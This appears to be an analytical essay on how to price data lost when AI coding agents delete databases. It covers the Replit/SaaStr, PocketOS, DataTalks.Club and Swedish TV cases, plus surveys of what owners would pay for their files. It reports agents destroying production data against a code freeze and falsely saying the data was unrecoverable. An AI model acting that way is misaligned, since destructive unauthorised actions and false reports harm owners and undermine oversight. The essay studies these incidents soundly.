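Within about a week of the deletion, the agent, Lemkin, Masad and the press had all assessed it. Lemkin gave his calmest statement to Fortune, which published it on 23 July in Nolan's (2025) *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*. The harshest press assessment is CPO Magazine's *Replit AI Meltdown Trashes Vibe Coding Project*.

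| Date in July 2025 | Who | Judgment | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Replit's agent | "Months of work" destroyed | Past effort |
| About 18 | Replit's agent | Severity of 95 out of 100 | Conduct, damage or both |
| 18 | Lemkin | He would never trust Replit again, and nobody could use it in production | Reliability of the tool |
| 20 | Masad | "Unacceptable", but backups exist and Lemkin will get a refund | Product design, recoverability and customer relations |
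| 20 or later | The Stack | A storm in a teacup | Whether the episode deserved the attention |
| Reported on or after 21 | Lemkin, in heise online | A demo app, though with real data; about 100 hours lost | Status of the app and working time |
| 23 | Lemkin, in Nolan | Replit's changes are good steps; he should have challenged the agent's claim | Progress of the tool and his own response |
| After Masad's reply | CPO Magazine | All work "irrevocably" deleted; weeks of work and hundreds of dollars lost | Time and spending |

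None of these judgments puts a value on the records.

### The agent's "months of work" and its score of 95

The agent's phrase "months of work" cannot describe the app, which was about eight days old. A Replit spokesperson told The Cyber Express that Lemkin had built and shipped the whole app in 10 days (*Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It*, 2025). The spokesperson was promoting the product, but the dates are consistent with this claim.

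"Months of work" might instead describe the records. Slashdot's *Replit Wiped Production Database, Faked Data to Cover Bugs, SaaStr Founder Says* says the executive records represented "months of authentic SaaStr data curation". It names no source for this, and the wording is close enough to the agent's that it may come from the same messages. A commenter under the Tom's Hardware article argued that a model asked to explain a failure produces an explanation common enough in its training text to be plausible. "Months of work" is what a contrite person might write after deleting a colleague's files. Without a record of who compiled the contacts and when, the phrase can't be used to measure the work lost. Even if it was accurate, the rollback restored most or all of that work.

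The score of 95 is harder to classify because the outlets describe the question differently. The Register says Lemkin asked the agent to rank the severity of its actions, which would make the score a judgment of conduct. Tom's Hardware calls it a score on a "data catastrophe scale", but also says the agent was grading its own bad behaviour. The quoted parts of the agent's confession mention the destroyed data but focus on broken trust, ignored instructions and missing permission.

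The 95 doesn't measure the loss under either description. The agent gave no unit or comparison, so a reader can't tell what a 50 would have meant. The same agent had also declared the data unrecoverable. If the 95 included permanent loss, it was out of date by 19 July. If the agent was rating only its disobedience, the 95 was never an estimate of loss, and the rollback gave no reason to change it.

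### Lemkin's change of mind

Lemkin posted on 18 July, before he knew about the rollback, that he would never trust Replit again. California Insider reports that he wrote the post when he had no ability to roll back the changes, and the same article quotes Masad on the one-click restore.

Lemkin kept objecting after the rollback, which suggests that permanent loss was not his main objection. On 19 July he acknowledged that the rollback had worked but still complained that a tool can't be allowed to overwrite a production database. The next day he tried another freeze, which by his account the agent violated within seconds, and he found that Replit could not guarantee to run a unit test (a small automatic check of the code) without deleting a database. These complaints concern what the tool might do next time, and they are just as serious even if he lost nothing the first time.

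By 22 July Lemkin was saying he would keep using Replit, and he had answered Masad's list of fixes with "Mega improvements - love it!" The data had been back since the 19th, so the recovery alone can't explain his change in attitude. In SaaStr's later posts he describes himself as a "mass convert" with more than 12 apps built, and he has given a presentation at Replit about them. The first post and the later ones are mostly product reviews, so it is a mistake to read the first as a measure of the loss and the later ones as a correction.

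His statement to Fortune is more useful for an assessment. He said that if it happened again, he would challenge the agent's claim about the database and find out that it was wrong. This at least separates the deletion from the agent's false report about it. The false report caused some of the distress and possibly some of the delay.

### Masad's apology and the refund

Masad wrote on 20 July that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". That is a criticism of how Replit had built its product, and it applies whether the database contained customer orders or random text. He also wrote that Replit had backups and that a user could restore an entire project with one click, which does bear on what was lost. As chief executive, he had an obvious interest in saying so, but Lemkin had reported a working rollback the day before, when he was still angry with the company.

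NDTV quotes Replit's offer to refund Lemkin "for the trouble". Masad named no sum, and none of the July reports says whether Lemkin received a refund. If it covered his usage charges for about a week, the July posts suggest a refund of a little over $800. That total adds the $607.70 and the further $200 or so, although CPO Magazine reads the $200 as part of the $607.70.

He had incurred those charges by 17 July, before the deletion, and would have owed them anyway, but CPO Magazine counts them among the damages.

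### Were 100 hours lost?

Most of the longer accounts give a figure of 100 hours. TechTarget and Rebholz say Lemkin spent that long building the app, and SaaStr writes that the deletion came after "100+ straight hours" of work. In the LinkedIn video, Lemkin gave a figure of 80 hours for the previous week. Only heise online reports that he lost around 100 hours of working time because of the incident.

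That would be right if the deletion had destroyed what Lemkin made in those hours. Most of the 100 hours had gone into prompting and testing, which produced the app's code. The code was separate from the database, and Replit kept earlier versions of it in Git. NDTV wrote that the tool had deleted "an entire code base", and The Cyber Express and Gil both mentioned the codebase in their titles, but the posts by Lemkin and Masad that these articles quote refer to a database.

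Lemkin might have meant that the hours were wasted because the project failed. SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer* supports this reading. It calls the project a spectacular failure, with a matching algorithm too complicated to debug and security too poor for production even if the app had worked. The app would have failed for those reasons without any deletion. A loss counts as a result of the deletion only if Lemkin would still have had the thing lost had the agent left the database alone, so a secure, working app can't be counted.

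The assessment should count only the hours he spent establishing what had happened, questioning the agent, running the rollback and checking the result. Nobody published that total, but it was probably far less than 100 hours, since the first reports of the deletion and the news of the rollback are about a day apart. The agent's false answer, which SaaStr says nearly prevented the recovery, may account for some of that time.

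### Whether it was a production database

The Stack called the affair a social media storm in a "vibe-coded teacup" and doubted that "production" was the right word for a quickly made pet project. It also suggested that Lemkin should have read Replit's documentation on rollbacks.

The Stack was right early on about the recovery. The advice about documentation concerns blame. The remaining argument, that the project was trivial, depends on what "production" means.

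In its technical sense, "production" describes a database's place in a system. Masad used the word too, as did heise online, which also reported Lemkin's description of the app as a demo. Both descriptions can be true, because a developer can publish a demo and connect it to a live database. The size of the loss depends on whether anyone relied on the app. SaaStr describes it as something "we were working to build" for its community, and none of the reports mentions an outside user, a paying customer or an interrupted service. The Stack was therefore probably right that the outage did little harm.

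The Stack judged the app but did not examine the records, so its assessment doesn't show that the records were worth little. A hastily built app can hold contacts that took years to gather, and Lemkin distinguished the app from its contents when he described a demo with real data. Some Slashdot readers were more dismissive than The Stack. One bet that Lemkin had no backups, although the summary above the comment said the rollback had worked.

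### How complete the recovery was

Accounts of the recovery range from total loss to full restoration:

- CPO Magazine has the agent "irrevocably" deleting all of Lemkin's work. The SaaStr guide says "Thousands of entries. Gone." and doesn't mention a recovery.
- TechSpot's *Vibe coding dream turns to nightmare as Replit deletes developer's database* says he recovered "a previous version of the database".
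- The Register reports simply that the rollback worked, and Futurism's *Oops, AI Did It Again* says that it restored his data.

The claims of total loss are wrong. Lemkin's post of 19 July contradicts them, as does SaaStr's earlier account, which refers to "our eventual successful data recovery". The guide is also unreliable in other respects. It puts the length of the project at a month, while SaaStr's earlier account puts it at nine days. It also presents a text beginning with "JFC" as the agent's "exact message", but The Register quotes that exclamation from Lemkin's own post about the rollback.

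TechSpot's wording is compatible with a full recovery but doesn't establish one. Every rollback returns a previous version, so the loss depends on how much had changed since. Lemkin was working long days with an agent that triggered checkpoints as it went, so the last good one was probably no more than hours old. If he had asked for a freeze on all changes, there should also have been few legitimate new records to lose. Counting the executives and companies after the rollback and comparing the totals with 1,206 and 1,196 would have been a simple test, but none of the accounts reports such a count.

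The sources also disagree about who restored the database. Gil says Lemkin retrieved it himself, and Nolan says he recovered it manually. heise online describes a backup that could be imported. Fast Company's interview with Masad credits Replit with the recovery. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, on blogs.ua.es, reproduces the opening of that interview. Perhaps these are loose descriptions of one event, in which Lemkin clicked a button and Replit's system restored the data. But if Replit's staff had to step in, the restoration effort included their time, and Lemkin's day without the database would be weak evidence of how long another customer might wait.

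### What would have settled the value

The most important missing fact is where the records came from. The SaaStr guide says the app was to draw on "our extensive SaaStr database and relationships", and Futurism describes the entries as part of SaaStr's professional network. If Lemkin had copied the contacts from a database that SaaStr still held, he would only have had to import them again, even if the rollback had failed. If he had assembled or corrected them inside the app, the agent may have deleted the only up-to-date copy. The phrase "months of curation" is consistent with both possibilities, since that work could have produced a master copy that was never at risk.

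Lemkin could easily have said whether other copies of the data existed, but he didn't in any of the posts and interviews quoted in the coverage, and no reporter seems to have asked. Reporters had the agent's confession to quote, which made a better story than the question of backups.

The planned use is better documented, though only in accounts written after the deletion. According to the guide, Lemkin wanted a matchmaking service that would introduce founders to vice-presidents they might hire or work with. Fast Company describes a more modest product, a front end for a database of business contacts. Neither gives a launch date, a price or an expected number of users. The guide describes the app as unfit for production, which suggests that this use was worth little by then, even with the data. SaaStr could still have used accurate contacts for its events or for another app.

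Lemkin's posts give only a rough limit of about a day for the time needed to restore the data. An assessor who had the hours of work and the result of a record count could have calculated what the deletion actually cost. Estimating the cost without the rollback would also require knowing where the records came from and what other copies existed. Any cost estimate based on the published figures has to assume most of this information.

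### The promised postmortem

Masad promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened". A software postmortem is a written account of a failure that normally includes a timeline, the cause and the extent of the damage. This one could have included the time of the command, the number of rows deleted, the checkpoint restored and any difference between the two versions.

Replit does not appear to have published a postmortem. Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025), a catalogue of company blogs, lists seven Replit posts for the month. One from 21 July announces separate databases for development and production. The closest to a postmortem is *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*, from 29 July, which names Lemkin and refers to the accidental deletion. According to Plushcap's summary, the 589-word post is about product features and doesn't discuss the number of records,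 their recovery or their value. A later engineering post, Brewster and Chávez's *Inside Replit's Snapshot Engine*, covers the technology for reversing an agent's changes, and its summary doesn't mention the July case.

Replit may have completed the investigation and kept it private, or shared it with Lemkin. The company may also have considered Masad's interview with Fast Company, which had "what really happened" in its headline, a sufficient explanation. If Neon kept the usual seven days of history for Lemkin's project, the versions from just before and just after the deletion would have expired by about 25 July, four days before the blog post that named him. Replit could then no longer have compared the two versions unless someone there had saved them.

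## Pricing restoration, re-creation and loss of use

An assessor prices a deletion much as an insurer prices a shop fire, by comparing the owner's position afterwards with what it would have been if the agent had not deleted the data.

### The accounting rule

For data with a practical use, the sum has four terms:

> loss = restoration cost + re-creation cost of what stays missing + net income lost in the meantime + extra expense

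Suppose a coding agent deletes a print shop's order database on a Monday morning, and the newest backup dates from Saturday night. (The shop and its figures are invented.)

Restoring the backup costs the shop $400, for five hours of a contractor's time at $80 an hour. Restoration cost also includes failed attempts that were reasonable at the time, such as an evening the owner spent running recovery software that found nothing.

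Re-creation cost covers the 30 orders that came in on Sunday, after the backup. A clerk phones each customer and takes the order again. At 10 minutes a call and $30 an hour, that costs $150.

Net income lost is smaller than the sales lost. The shop turns away $1,200 of work on Monday, but customers bring $300 of it back on Tuesday. The shop saves $400 in paper and ink by not doing the other $900 of work, so it loses $500 of net income. An assessor who entered the full $1,200 would more than double this term.

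Extra expense is what the owner spends beyond the usual costs to keep working in the meantime. The shop sends one urgent job to another printer and pays $250 more than the job would have cost in-house. Its total loss is $1,300.

An hour of labor is often the hardest item to price. A contractor sends an invoice, but a salaried employee costs the firm the same wages whether they restore databases or do their normal work. The firm loses the work the employee set aside. If that work would have brought in income, the assessor can count either the hours or the income, but not both.

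The formula should use the cost of re-creating the data or its worth to the owner, whichever is lower. If remaking a file would cost $5,000 and the file is worth $800 to its owner, the owner will sensibly do without it, and the loss is $800. The worth of an old customer list may be easy to estimate, but family photos have no market price, so only the owner can supply a figure.

### Figures to leave out of the sum

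Market value should never be added to re-creation cost, although it is the most tempting addition. Suppose a company could sell a deleted mailing list for $30,000 and can rebuild it for $20,000. Once it has rebuilt the list, it can still sell it, so compensation for both amounts, $50,000, would leave the company $30,000 better off than if nothing had happened. A market price can, however, replace the re-creation cost. If another supplier sells an equivalent list for $12,000, buying that list is cheaper than rebuilding, and the loss falls to $12,000 plus the interruption.

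Spending from before the deletion doesn't belong in the sum either, because the owner would have spent that money anyway. Old timesheets can still help estimate how long re-creation will take. If a report took 50 hours to write, rewriting it will probably take 50 hours or fewer, since the author already knows what to put in it. But claiming both the original hours and the rewriting hours would count the same report twice.

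Counting subscription fees is a simple example of this mistake. If a user pays $25 a month for a service and can't use it for a day, the harm is what the user couldn't do that day, and the net income term already covers it. The user may feel entitled to about 80 cents back, but adding that amount would count the same loss twice.

Loss assessments also commonly include new safeguards, such as a second backup service bought after a deletion, but these protect against future deletions. A refund from the vendor changes who bears the loss but not its size, so the assessor should record it on a separate line.

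### A price for the Replit deletion

If the rollback had failed, most of the loss would have been the cost of rebuilding the contact records. The agent reported 1,206 executives in its messages. Assuming that each record takes 10 minutes to research and an hour of work costs $100, rebuilding them all would take 201 hours and cost $20,100. This estimate also assumes that the search for an executive turns up the company's details, that every record was real and wanted, and that SaaStr had no other copy.

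Each row after the first changes one of those assumptions.

| Assumption | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Base case: 1,206 records, 10 minutes each, $100 an hour | 201 | $20,100 |
| A script finds most details, leaving 2 minutes a record | 40.2 | $4,020 |
| Someone must confirm details by phone, at 30 minutes a record | 603 | $60,300 |
| An assistant does the work for $30 an hour | 201 | $6,030 |
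| The 1,196 company records need 10 minutes each as well | 400.3 | $40,033 |
| Half the executives were invented or no longer useful | 100.5 | $10,050 |
| SaaStr still has the contacts and needs two hours to import them | 2 | $200 |

The results range from $200 to $60,300, and they spread further when several assumptions change together. For example, using a script and an assistant cuts the cost from $20,100 to $1,206. Asking SaaStr whether it held another copy would be a better first step than refining the hourly rate, because another copy would cut the base figure by 99%.

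The rollback worked, so Lemkin escaped the loss calculated here and only the interruption remains to be priced. If it took four hours of his time at $100 an hour, it cost $400. Both numbers are again assumptions. Two hours at $100 would make it $200, while 12 hours at $500 would make it $6,000. The higher rate could be reasonable because an assistant can look up contacts, but Lemkin had to deal with the agent himself, and an investor's time may be expensive.

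The other terms are probably close to zero, because nothing indicates that the app was earning money or was about to. If the checkpoint missed the last 20 records, replacing them would add 200 minutes of work, or $333.

An assessor working on 18 July would have had to allow for the data being either recoverable or lost. If the assessor gave even odds to the agent's claim that it was unrecoverable, the estimate would have been $10,450, which is half of $20,100 plus the full $400 for the interruption. A day later, the estimate would have been $400. The first estimate would have been reasonable on 18 July but wrong to use on 20 July.

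The $607.70 in usage charges can't be the measure of the loss under any of these assumptions, because they predate the deletion. Any fees for questioning the agent afterwards would count as a restoration cost.

The 100 hours Lemkin spent building the app are more misleading, because at $100 an hour they give a plausible estimate of $10,000. If the records had been lost, the cost would have depended on how long it takes to research contacts, not how long it took to build the app. The 100 hours would be good evidence only if the agent had destroyed the app itself and Lemkin had wanted to rebuild it.

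### PocketOS: two days without current bookings

The Replit calculation relies on assumptions because the app had no known customers and Lemkin published no record of the recovery work. PocketOS's customers needed the data the next morning because they are car rental firms that run their reservations, payments and vehicle tracking on its software. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* dates the deletion to Friday, 24 April 2026.

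The founder, Jer Crane, wrote a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that people had arrived on Saturday to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored the three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild the missing bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and Stripe payment histories.

Crane's account is much better evidence than a count of deleted files because he
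 identified which records were missing (three months of reservations and new sign-ups), who needed them, when, and where substitutes could be found. An assessor could count the bookings in Stripe, time how long it takes to rebuild a sample, and multiply. For example, if 2,000 bookings took five minutes each, at $40 an hour, the work would cost about $6,700. These inputs are invented because Crane didn't publish the number of bookings, customers or hours, but PocketOS could look up the number of bookings in a few minutes.

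Lost rentals would need a separate count. If a driver waits 20 minutes while a clerk searches old emails, then leaves with a car, the rental firm loses staff time but no rental. Only the drivers who went elsewhere belong in the net income term.

Reports differ on how long the disruption lasted. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, describes 30 hours of chaos. That figure comes from Crane's post and covers only the time up to when he wrote it, when the current data was still missing. Leib also reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces the announcement dated Monday 27 April, perhaps because of a time-zone difference. On either date, PocketOS was without its current data for about two days. For part of that time its customers could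 use the software, but it was running on the old backup. An assessor should price the hours with no service separately from the hours with outdated records.

Jake Cooper, chief executive of the hosting company Railway, told ABC News that his team restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The agent's command had also deleted the entries for PocketOS's backups, so the backups looked unavailable in Railway's interface. Most of the cost therefore came from the two days before anyone used the surviving copy.

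Sources also conflict on whether all the data returned. Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from the past few months, while Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all of it back. Techzine's description is probably an early account, since it matches the position on Saturday, when Crane had only the old backup and the bookings he could rebuild. Railway had a reason to present the recovery as complete, but Crane, who was publicly angry with the company and had contacted lawyers, had the opposite incentive and still announced that Railway had recovered the data. Full recovery is therefore better supported, although neither side has published a comparison of record counts.

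The recovery reduced the re-creation cost of the bookings to zero, but the hours already spent rebuilding them still count as extra expense, because the rental firms needed the bookings on Saturday morning. Crane also forecast several weeks' work on billing, because newer customers were in Stripe but not in the old backup, and someone would have had to match the two. Recovering the current database should have removed most of that work. The assessor should count only the hours PocketOS actually spent on it, plus any time needed to merge the weekend's new entries into the recovered database.

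The total also depends on whose loss the assessor is measuring. PocketOS bore the cost of Crane's day of work, and the rental firms bore the cost of the emergency work at the counters. If PocketOS gave those firms a free month, its loss would rise and theirs would fall by the same amount. Adding the firms' full losses to the value of the free month would count some of the harm twice.

Other Railway customers can't assume the same result. In the company's forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the owner of a deleted database cited the PocketOS recovery and asked for the same help. Someone pointed out in reply that PocketOS had lost a whole storage volume, which Railway's safeguards cover, whereas this owner had run a deletion command inside the database. Before applying the 30-minute restoration time to another case, an assessor needs to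 check that the host keeps a copy the deletion didn't alter.

### DataTalks.Club: a small bill and an irreplaceable archive

DataTalks.Club runs free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. The deletion of its production database has the most detailed recovery record of these cases. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by founder Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata), includes a timeline with clock times and a count of the recovered rows.

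Grigorev was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud servers to match a written description. Terraform keeps a "state file" that lists what exists. Grigorev had left that file on an old laptop, so on the new one Terraform had no record of what existed and began creating duplicates. Grigorev asked the agent to remove them, then copied over an archive of the old Terraform folder. The agent unpacked it, which replaced the current state file with one that described the live course platform. When the agent ran `terraform destroy`, it deleted the platform's database, network and servers.

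That was at about 11 p.m. on 26 February 2026. Grigorev upgraded to a paid support plan from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the hosting company, around midnight. By 12:30 a.m. AWS had found the snapshot it kept internally. A support call then lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and the database was back at about 10 p.m. the next evening. One of its tables contained 1,943,200 rows of course answers.

The support plan added about 10% to Grigorev's AWS bill. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says he couldn't open a technical ticket without the upgrade, while his own post presents it more as a way to get a faster reply. It was a restoration cost either way, but neither account gives the bill in dollars. Assuming a bill of $500 a month, the surcharge would be about $50 a month.

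How many months of the surcharge to count is a matter of judgment. The title of the post suggests that Grigorev kept the plan. The first month's surcharge paid for the recovery, and any minimum term would count as part of that cost. After that, he was paying for quick help in a future emergency, so counting a year's surcharge of $600 would overstate the loss. Including the cost of the nightly backups and deletion protection that he set up while waiting for AWS would also overstate it, because they guard against future incidents.

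His own time probably cost more than the plan. He opened tickets, joined the call, rebuilt the servers, reconnected the database and checked it. Assuming eight hours at $100 an hour, that time would come to $800. He spent some of it on improvements, such as combining several load balancers (the components that spread visitors across servers) into one. An assessor should leave out the hours spent on changes he would have wanted anyway, or deduct what the simpler setup saves him.

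The platform was down for nearly a day. DataTalks.Club probably lost little or no fee income, because its courses are free. Students couldn't see or submit homework. That loss was theirs and would need a separate assessment, though an extended deadline might have removed most of it.

Under these assumptions, the deletion cost Grigorev $850 in the first month. If AWS had found no snapshot, the formula would have been harder to apply. Grigorev was already working out how to recover the course then running, but he expected to lose the records of older courses permanently. If each answer took one minute to rewrite, replacing 1,943,200 answers would take about 32,400 hours, or nearly $650,000 at $20 an hour. Nobody would pay former students that much to redo homework from a course they had finished.

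The ceiling on re-creation cost applies here, so the loss would have been what the old answers were worth to Grigorev and the students, perhaps as a record of their progress or as material for improving the courses. That could be far below $650,000, and it can't be determined from row counts.

### The Challenge: lost edits and surviving footage

In October 2026, a finished season of the Swedish version of *The Challenge*, a physical competition for reality-show contestants, disappeared from a production company's server. The channel TV4 postponed the premiere from 22 November to 2027. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the company had given an AI agent access to the server and that the agent had deleted the whole project (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*).

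According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, TV4 first said, on the day the story appeared, that it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director then denied that an agent had acted on its own, which left open the possibility that someone had instructed one. At about 3 p.m. the channel announced that, according to its investigation, the cause was "the human factor" at the production company, Mastiff, and not AI.

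Nobody has published evidence that would settle the dispute. Aftonbladet's sources were anonymous. TV4 could draw on an investigation but kept the details private, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. When Wang and colleagues checked 253 incident reports against more detailed sources, they classed this one as contradicted. The report is therefore weak evidence about what agents do, but it remains useful for pricing because re-editing the season costs the same whether an agent or an employee deleted the edit.

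The backup of the edit failed, but the raw footage survived, so Mastiff has to remake only the edit. The loss therefore excludes the cost of filming, including travel, crew and the contestants' fees. Someone who reads that a "season" was deleted could easily price the whole production instead.

TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* quotes Aftonbladet's estimate that several hundred days of work were lost and that several hundred people would have to work on the replacement. The estimate probably refers to several hundred days of work in total, shared among many people. If 300 people each worked for 300 days, the total would be 90,000 working days, a huge effort for an edit that was meant to be ready within weeks.

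Remaking the edit would cost $150,000 if it took 300 days at an assumed $500 a day. "Several hundred" days could mean anything from 200 to 900, which gives a range of $100,000 to $450,000. The source's count may include filming days, which would have to be subtracted. The second edit should also go faster, since the editors have already chosen the scenes and know the story. If they need half the time, the $150,000 estimate drops to $75,000. Mastiff's timesheets for the original edit and the schedule for the new one would replace nearly all of these assumptions.

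The delay is harder to price. TV4 can't count all the advertising income it expected from the November broadcasts as a loss, because it will show another programme in that slot and can still sell advertising around *The Challenge* in 2027. Its loss is the difference between its income under the old schedule and its income under the new one, less any costs it avoids. Extra expenses might include a replacement programme and a second publicity campaign. TV4 had already spent the money on the first campaign, but if the posters gave a November date, it has to pay for a second campaign it would not otherwise have needed.

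Mastiff and TV4 have not published the contract that determines which of them pays for the new edit. Mastiff might bear the cost of the editing while TV4 bears the losses from the delay. An assessor would need both companies' accounts to calculate the combined loss, and would have to exclude any compensation that one paid to the other.

### Averages and headline sums

Existing collections of agent incidents are a poor source of typical costs for an owner who has no timesheets to work from. The registry by Kumar and colleagues, for example, has no usable figures for financial loss. Of the 253 reports that Wang and colleagues checked, 76 needed correction, usually of a number, a date or a model's name. An average taken from press coverage would include such errors and leave out the many small deletions that owners reverse without telling anyone.

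Even accurate data could give a misleading average. If nine deletions cost $400 each and a tenth costs $450,000, the mean is $45,360, which is more than a hundred times what each of the first nine owners lost and about a tenth of what the last one lost. A useful study would report the range, separate recovered data from data that stayed missing, and measure hours, outside bills and lost income the same way for every owner.

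Single figures without a breakdown have a similar problem. In a list of earlier incidents involving Cursor, Crane mentions a "$57K CMS deletion" (a CMS, or content management system, is the software behind a website's pages) but doesn't explain there what the $57,000 covers. It could be the bill for rebuilding the site, which would belong in the sum, or the original price of the system, which would not. It could also be an estimate of lost sales, which would need a deduction for the costs the company avoided.

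## Asking owners what the data was worth to them

Economists value things with no market price, such as family photos, by asking the owner for one of two figures. Willingness to pay is the most the owner would pay to get the data back. Willingness to accept is the least the owner would take to give it up.

Owners can demand much more to give up data than they would pay to recover it. Suppose Maya would pay up to £300 to recover ten years of lost photos. She should hire a recovery firm that charges £200 and turn down one that charges £400. But if someone had offered her money to erase the same photos before they were lost, she might have refused anything below £2,000.

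### Why owners ask for more than they would pay

Maya can pay only what she has or can borrow, but she can refuse an offer of any size. If she has £300 in the bank, her willingness to pay may be no higher than that, however much she loves the photos.

The gap also depends on whether money can buy a substitute. If an agent deletes a film that costs £10 to download again, £10 fully compensates the owner, so both figures should be about £10. Money can't replace pictures of a child's first birthday, so the two figures for those can be further apart.

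People also tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. When an assessor asks what Maya would pay to get her photos back, they are already gone, so their return is a gain. When the assessor asks what she would accept for them, she still has them and imagines losing them. Some of the gap between the two answers may be bargaining, since a person claiming compensation has a reason to overstate the value and a buyer has a reason to understate it.

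Which figure to use depends on the decision. Maya can use her willingness to pay to decide whether to hire the recovery firm. Her willingness to accept is a better guide to compensation, because the photos were already hers and she never agreed to give them up.

### Surveys of what people would pay for their own files

Most of the evidence comes from research on ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment for the key. For *An economic analysis of ransomware and its welfare consequences* (2020), Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Cartwright surveyed 149 people at the University of Kent. Many were students, and the average age was 24.

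Half of the respondents imagined that they had lost every file on their computer through their own mistake and that only a private recovery company could get the files back. They wrote down the most they would pay. They then imagined that a virus had locked the files and that they could claim compensation. To discourage inflated claims, the researchers warned them that if they asked for too much, the authorities would recover the files and pay them nothing. The other half answered similar questions about an insurance claim and about a ransom that was certain to bring the files back.

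The median willingness to pay was £50 and the mean £103. For willingness to accept, the median was £100 and the mean £719, because a few people asked for very large sums. Answers did not differ significantly between the two halves, so it seems to have mattered little whether the money went to a company or to criminals.

Cartwright, Cartwright and Xue (2021), in *The value of data*, put similar questions to larger groups. They surveyed a representative sample of 2,002 people in the UK, supplied by the polling company YouGov. They separately surveyed 404 people in work, this time telling them to imagine having no backup and replacing the compensation claim with an offer of money to delete all their files as part of an experiment.

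| Survey | Sample | Basis for willingness to accept | Median willingness to pay | Median willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez-Castro and colleagues | 149 people at a university | Compensation, with nothing for an excessive claim | £50 | £100 |
| Cartwright and colleagues, YouGov | 2,002 people, about half of whom gave figures | Compensation after a virus | £50 | £700 |
| Cartwright and colleagues, people in work | 404 people | Payment for deleting the files | £100 | £5,000 |

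Willingness to pay only doubles between these surveys, while willingness to accept rises fiftyfold. YouGov respondents faced no penalty for asking too much, which could explain part of the rise from £100 to £700, although the samples also differed in age. The £5,000 is harder to attribute to greed or anger, because that question mentioned neither criminals nor compensation. Cartwright and colleagues suggest that people may resist destroying their own files without a good reason.

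They recommend £700 to £1,000 as the average cost to a person of losing their files. That is a reasonable starting point for estimating harm across a population, but none of the respondents had to hand over money or files. In the YouGov survey, only 1,006 of the 2,002 people gave a figure for what they would pay, and the rest said they didn't know or preferred not to answer. Perhaps many people have never thought about their files in this way and can't do so while filling in a questionnaire.

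An average is also a poor guide to the value of one owner's loss. About half of the YouGov respondents who gave a figure would have paid less than £50, and about a sixth more than £500. Photos seem to be one reason for the spread. In *An investigation of individual willingness to pay ransomware*, Cartwright, Cartwright and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,798 people in the UK and found that those who stored photos were more willing to pay a ransom. An assessor might therefore ask about photos first, but the finding doesn't provide a price per photo.

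### How the wording and timing change the answer

In a third survey, of 219 people in work, Cartwright and colleagues replaced the open question with a fixed price. Each person read that a recovery company charged £100, £300 or £500 and answered whether they would pay, on a scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes".

At £100, 27% said they would definitely pay, and 75% said they would definitely or probably pay. In the survey that let workers name their own maximum, 63% gave £100 or more. At £500, only 4% would definitely pay, but 37% would definitely or probably pay. If Maya tells an assessor that she would "probably" pay £500, her answer is weaker evidence of what the data is worth to her than it may seem.

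The wording also has to make clear whether another copy exists. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues give the example of a victim who values her files at $1,000 but would pay no ransom because she has a recent backup. The YouGov question described the recovery company as the only way to get the files back, but didn't tell people to assume they had no backup. Some of the many zero answers may therefore have come from people who had copies and whose files could still be worth a great deal to them.

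Gassmann, Beck and colleagues (2024), in *Valuation of Confidentiality and Availability in a Personal Ransomware Attack Scenario*, found the same effect in an experiment with more than 800 people in Germany. About 44% of those who imagined losing access to their data would pay to get it back. People were more likely to refuse if they had good backups or thought paying criminals was immoral, and neither reason depends on what the files are worth.

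Emotion also mattered in the German experiment. People who felt scared were more likely to pay, while those with strong negative emotions were more likely to refuse. An owner's answer in the first hour after a deletion may therefore depend on whether they are frightened or angry. The UK government's *The experiences and impacts of ransomware attacks on individuals and organisations* reports that stress was especially common among real victims while the extent of the damage was unclear, which is another reason to finish the inventory before asking for a price.

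People may ask for less compensation once they have been through an attack. In the YouGov survey, previous ransomware victims asked for less than otherwise similar respondents. They may have learned that they could manage without the files, or they may have started keeping backups. To find out, researchers would need to question the same owners before and after a loss, which none of these surveys did.

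One recent case shows how quickly an owner's willingness to pay can change. In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* quotes the message he found afterwards, which reported that Claude had deleted his final syllabus for autumn 2026 and a set of class notes from 2023 and had not restored them. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* describes the notes as a full year of lectures on constitutional law.

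Baude replied "WTF!!!!", then recovered everything through Dropbox, which keeps earlier versions of files. He might have paid a lot for the notes before he knew that would work. He would have paid nothing once he had them back, though they were just as useful for teaching. To learn what the notes are worth to him, an assessor has to ask what he would have paid if Dropbox had kept no copy.

By November most of the autumn term was over, so losing the syllabus then would probably have mattered less to Baude than losing it in September. The lecture notes would have stayed useful for as long as he taught the course.

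### What owners have said about value

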